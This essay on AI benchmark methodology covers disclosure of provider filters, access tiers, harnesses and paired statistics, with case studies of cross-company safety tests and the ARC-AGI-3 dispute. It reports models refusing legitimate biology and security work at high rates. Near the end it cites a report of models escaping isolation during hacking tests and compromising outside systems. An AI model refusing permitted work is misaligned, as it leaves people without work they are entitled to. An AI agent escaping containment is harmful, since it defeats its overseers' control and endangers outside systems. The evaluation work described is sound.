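The interface field should also name the harness, or scaffold, that runs the model as an agent. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) argues that a benchmark report should identify the model and the harness together. It cites research in which changing the harness affected scores more than changing the model, and reversed the models' ranking. The provider's name matters most when an evaluator buys access from a reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tests "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models and may misstate which model answers.

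A single refusal rate can hide whether a request was blocked by the provider or by a filter the customer added. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, counted the two separately. On legitimate biology questions, providers refused 33.1% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 32.0% to Sonnet 4.6, but none to Gemini 3.5 or o4-mini. A laboratory that added its own filter to Opus 4.8 and reported only the total would blame its filter for refusals that happened before the filter ran.

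Some published tests already include dates and logs. *BioTIER* (2026), a study of refusals in biology, gives the run dates for each of its 52 models. *BioDisclose* (2026), a biomedical safety benchmark, records the API identifier, time and response status of its requests. It states that repeating the test requires matching the provider's behaviour as well as the model name.

Evaluators can't always match or even observe that behaviour. *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of how openly providers document changes to their models, lists hidden system prompts and internal routing rules among the things outsiders can't see. Evaluators should write "unknown" in these cases, because readers might take a blank to mean that nothing was there.

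### Two published studies checked against the record

#### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) reports that both companies relaxed "some model-external safeguards" (roughly, provider-side filters) that would have interfered with the tests. The report doesn't name the safeguards, so readers can't tell whether the two companies relaxed equivalent ones.

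OpenAI also reports testing the Claude models over a public API, which a reader might take to mean an ordinary account. According to Techzine (2025), the companies had temporary special access with relaxed filters. Both can be true, so the record has separate fields for the interface and the account.

The missing details matter less here than they would on a leaderboard, because OpenAI wanted to see what kinds of bad behaviour the models might attempt and said it was not making an exact comparison. But the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions on its hallucination tests, which OpenAI took as a sign that the models could recognise their own uncertainty. A reader who saw only a total refusal rate might have attributed these refusals to a filter.

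Techzine reports that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access shortly afterwards over a terms-of-use dispute, which both companies said was unrelated to the tests. OpenAI would then have needed a new agreement to repeat them.

#### The Oversight Board's study of political speech

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) discloses much more. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models to criticize governments and leaders in ten places. For flyers and satirical poems, the models refused 34% of requests about places with strict speech laws and 14% of those about the other places.

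The Board reports that it used Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure in March 2026, with most servers in the United States and an Australian internet address. It switched off the cloud services' extra content filters to study the underlying models. It also gives the system prompt, the temperature and the exact model versions.

The Board reported missing answers more carefully than most evaluators do. Of 14,000 planned responses, 476 never arrived because of technical failures. The Board checked whether these failures were concentrated in particular models or places, which could have been a sign of a disguised filter, and found no significant pattern.

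The Board lists the identifiers for Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a table but calls the models "Claude Opus 4" and "Claude Sonnet 4" everywhere else, which are the names of two older models that OpenAI tested in 2025. Someone who matched the two studies' results by model name would be comparing different models.

### Testing every model on two tiers

Good disclosure can't make an unequal test equal. An evaluator who wants to compare both delivered performance and underlying capability can use this design:

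1. Choose the tasks, harness and scoring rule before seeing any results.
2. Run every model on default access, with fallback on where the provider offers it, and log every block.
3. In the same week, run every model again on the highest tier the evaluator can get from its provider.
4. Compare the models with each other only within a tier. Compare each model with itself across tiers to see what the filters cost it.

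The higher tier must use the same weights as the lower tier. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, for example, has been trained further, so the evaluator should report it as a separate model, not as GPT-5.6 Sol without filters. Switching from Fable to Mythos is acceptable because only the safeguards differ.

#### A hypothetical example with 200 tasks

In a hypothetical comparison, Models A and B each attempt the same 200 programming and security tasks once, and blocked tasks count as failures. With default access, filters block 50 tasks for Model A and 4 for Model B, but on the higher tier they block almost none for either model.

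| | Model A passes | Model B passes | A's lead | 95% interval for A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default access | 108 (54%) | 128 (64%) | −10 points | −17 to −3 |
| Highest available tier | 146 (73%) | 130 (65%) | +8 points | +2 to +14 |

Model B is the better choice for an ordinary customer, but Model A is better for one with the higher tier. An evaluator who tested A on the higher tier and B on default access would report a nine-point lead for A. If the access levels were swapped, B would lead by 11 points.

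The intervals are paired, meaning they use the difference between the models' scores on each task. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this because models tend to do well or badly on the same questions. Pairing removes the uncertainty that comes from drawing an easy or hard set of tasks.

When each model gets one pass-or-fail attempt per task, the calculation uses only the total number of tasks, *n*, and the number that only one model passed. Let *u* be the number that only A passed and *v* the number that only B passed. A's lead is d = (u − v)/n, and its standard error is √{[(u + v)/n − d²]/n}.

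On the higher tier, A passed 28 tasks that B failed, and B passed 12 that A failed. A's lead is 16/200, or 8 points, with a standard error of √[(0.20 − 0.0064)/200], or 3.1 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. On default access, A passed 16 tasks that B failed and B passed 36 that A failed, which gives a standard error of 3.5 points.

Publishing per-task results can settle a comparison that total scores alone would leave uncertain. If the evaluator had published only the two totals, readers would have had to treat them as independent. The standard error on the higher tier would then have been 4.6 points and the interval −1 to +17, too wide to establish that A was ahead.

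The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. If ten tasks come from the same piece of software, a model that handles it well may pass all ten, and a filter may block all ten. The evaluator should then group related tasks when calculating the uncertainty, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises for related questions.

Leaderboards need a further correction because they compare many models. Ten models make 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, about two of those pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired method to any number of models and recommends correcting for the number of comparisons. Both results in the example would still be significant after correcting for testing two tiers, because each lead is more than 2.5 standard errors from zero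 and the corrected threshold is about 2.24.

### Measuring what an account permits

The highest tier at one company may allow work that another company's highest tier blocks. An evaluator can measure the difference by sending the same set of ordinary tasks through every account. The tasks should be easy enough for all the models to complete, so that a missing answer indicates a lack of permission rather than ability.

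*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses a design that evaluators could adapt. It has 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Within a set, the task stays the same while the target changes from a harmless human protein to one from a dangerous pathogen, and then to a toxin or a protein from an even more tightly controlled organism. Some sets involve routine scripting, which models should almost never refuse. The benchmark also includes 15 requests that every model should refuse.

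Weidener and colleagues found that refusal rates across 19 models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Of the outright refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% carried the same reason code. They concluded that the refusals came more from the route used to access the model than from its weights. They compared different models, but an evaluator could send a similar set of prompts to one model through several accounts.

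Testers must keep the wording of their prompts fixed, including the system prompt. When Weidener and colleagues changed the system prompt for five models, refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for Anthropic's models but by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the others. Testers also shouldn't claim to have permission. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that removing such claims from defensive security requests cut refusals from 21.8% to 13.7%, possibly because models treat the claim as a trick.

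Here is what an evaluator might find with 20 tasks of each kind on two companies' lower tiers. The numbers are invented.

| Kind of task | Answered at Company X | Answered at Company Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programming | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Checking and fixing a reported flaw | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Writing an exploit for a supplied test program | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Routine biology | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

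The evaluator could compare the models on programming and defensive security with these accounts. For exploits, it would need either to get a higher tier at Company Y or to describe the result as delivered performance. Twenty tasks are enough to reveal such a large difference but not a small one. A filter that blocks none of the 20 might still block up to about 14% of similar tasks.

Running the set before and after a benchmark would also show whether the account's permissions changed during the test. It would reveal evaluator mistakes, such as forgetting to switch on Daybreak for an OpenAI project.

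The programmer Simon Willison has suggested a shared "conformance suite" for models that many companies host, so that providers or customers can check that a model works properly on a given service. He notes that such checks are harder because models don't always give the same answer to the same prompt. An account check needs repeated attempts for the same reason.

Counting answers also takes care, because a model's own refusal may not be marked as one. *BioTIER* had three other models vote on whether each response contained what the prompt asked for, and they agreed about 96% of the time. The votes measure whether a response was relevant, not whether it was correct. Short tasks underestimate how often a filter will interrupt a long one, so the set should include a few tasks with many steps.

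### What should evaluators standardize?

#### The dispute over ARC-AGI-3

In July 2026, OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about how to test GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the model has to discover. ARC Prize tested the model with the same simple harness it uses for every company and gave it an official score of 7.8%.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the model's low score to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One retains the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarizes old messages instead of deleting them. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

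The new score looked better than Claude Opus 5's official 30.2%, but official scores come from ARC Prize's semi-private games, so the two results differ in tasks as well as settings. The comparison therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was better than Claude Opus 5.

François Chollet of ARC Prize was willing to accept such settings if testers clearly reported both the settings and the cost. According to The Decoder, he still ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark and saw "a potential parity issue" if providers ran with different settings.

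ARC Prize chose to report scores both with a standard harness and with one that uses the provider's own features for managing long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best score as 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider's features. The gap was larger at low reasoning effort, 17.5% against 98.0%. ARC Prize says the first harness measures how models compare under the same minimal conditions, and the second measures how well a model does with the tools its provider designed for it.

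#### The public system, the unfiltered model, or both

Evaluators must also choose whether to leave each provider's filters in place. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* recommends reporting what a developer can count on in practice, which favours testing the public system. *BioDisclose* does this by leaving every provider's safety settings unchanged. Anyone with an ordinary account can repeat such a test, and no evaluator gains from a private agreement. But a filter change can alter the result overnight, and the score may reveal little about what the model can do without filters.

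Testing with filters removed measures capability more consistently and suits government bodies that assess risk. The US institute CAISI did this when it compared American and Chinese models. But few outsiders can repeat such a test, and even without filters the models aren't fully comparable, because some still refuse more often than others.

Publishing both runs is the best choice for cybersecurity, biology and AI development, where filters block the most. For most other subjects, a default run is probably enough. An evaluator can use the blocked share to decide whether one run is enough.

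If blocked tasks count as failures, lifting a filter can raise a model's score by at most the share of tasks it blocked. A model that leads by more than its rival's blocked share would stay ahead without the filters, barring chance and hidden limits. In the 200-task example, Model B led by 10 points on default access, but filters had blocked 25% of Model A's tasks, so the evaluator needed the second run. The evaluator could have skipped that run if filters had blocked only 4% of Model A's tasks.

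### Objections to the design

#### It would double the cost

Artificial Analysis spent about $2,200 to run Humanity's Last Exam once on Fable 5. An established company can afford a second run of a benchmark like that, but a university group may not be able to. Agent tests can cost far more. The six standard runs of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, one at each effort setting, cost about $240,000 together. Six more runs with OpenAI's features cost about $118,000. All 12 runs exceeded the limit of $10,000 per run in ARC Prize's policy.

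An evaluator can save money by repeating only part of the benchmark on the higher tier. For Model A in the example, it could rerun the 50 blocked tasks and a random 30 of the others, which would add 40% to the cost, compared with 100% for a full rerun. The 30 extra tasks would show whether the new tier had changed anything besides the blocks. If it had, the evaluator would need the full rerun.

#### Some evaluators can't get verified

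An evaluator without higher-tier access can still publish the default score and the blocked share. In the example, these would show that Model A's unfiltered score was between 54% and 79%, and Model B's between 64% and 66%. Because the ranges overlap, the evaluator should say that it can't rank the models' underlying capability. A verified organization could then run the same scripts and publish the unfiltered scores.

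Evaluators should record whether they applied for access and what happened. Mahato had chosen a service from another provider for the fourth of the paper's six studies, but it became unavailable before data collection began. The plan ruled out switching to another service, so the paper lists the study as incomplete, and readers can see why it has no result.

#### Program terms may forbid it

The public rules for OpenAI's and Anthropic's cybersecurity programs don't mention benchmarks, but they restrict work for others. An evaluator should ask for written permission to run the benchmark, compare the results with a competitor's, and publish them. If the provider wants to approve the text before publication, the evaluator should disclose that condition in the record.

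Secret tasks are harder to accommodate. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company's policies for these models apply on every platform, including other companies' clouds, so moving the test elsewhere won't avoid them. If the evaluator can't get acceptable retention terms, it could run only its public tasks on the higher tier. The comparison would then be fair for those tasks but wouldn't cover the secret ones.

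#### Providers could tune filters to known tests

A provider that wants fewer false alarms from its filter will start with examples that are easy to find, such as public benchmarks. The filter might then pass every harmless task in a well-known benchmark while still blocking similar requests from customers, even if the provider didn't intend to mislead anyone.

Evaluators can write new tasks for each round and compare how often the filter blocks new and old tasks. If it blocks 2% of the old tasks and 20% of the new ones, the old set no longer represents ordinary use. *Silent Updates* suggests rotating benchmarks or giving qualified outsiders private test questions, but says this would probably only reduce the problem. The provider sees the new questions as soon as someone sends them.

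#### Published block rates could help attackers

Charnock and colleagues suggest letting evaluators inspect sensitive details, including the thresholds at which a filter acts, under supervision and for a limited time, to keep those details from attackers.

Publishing a list of the individual blocked tasks is the main concern, more than publishing the overall share. For a public benchmark on default access, an attacker could produce the same list by running the tasks, so publishing it mainly saves them effort. The case for withholding the list is stronger when the tasks are secret or the account has a higher access tier. In those cases, the evaluator could publish totals by category and share the full list with another evaluator who can check the calculations.

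Tests without filters can also cause harm directly. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* cites OpenAI's report that in July 2026 its models escaped their isolation during internal hacking tests and compromised outside systems. The tests ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses on its public products. An evaluator that can't securely contain a hacking agent shouldn't run the unfiltered half of the design, even if a provider offers access.

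### What requires the provider's help

Evaluators can do much of this without asking anyone, in some cases with existing tools such as UK AISI's Inspect.

| Measure | Does it need the provider's help? |
|---|---|
| Completing the nine-field record | No, if the evaluator marks hidden settings as unknown |
| Testing on default access and counting blocks | No, as long as the API reports them |
| Checking what an account permits | No, for accounts the evaluator already has |
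| Calculating paired uncertainty | No |
| Testing on a higher tier | Yes, it has to approve the account |
| Testing with every filter off | Yes, usually through a separate agreement |
| Keeping secret tasks out of the provider's records | Yes, it has to agree to store nothing |
| Repeating a test with last month's filter | Yes, it has to keep the old filter and make it available |
| Confirming that an account has no hidden flags | Yes, although tests from an ordinary account can reveal large differences |

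Providers could, with little effort, include a filter version number in every response. Evaluators would then know when a filter had changed, even if the provider kept the details secret.
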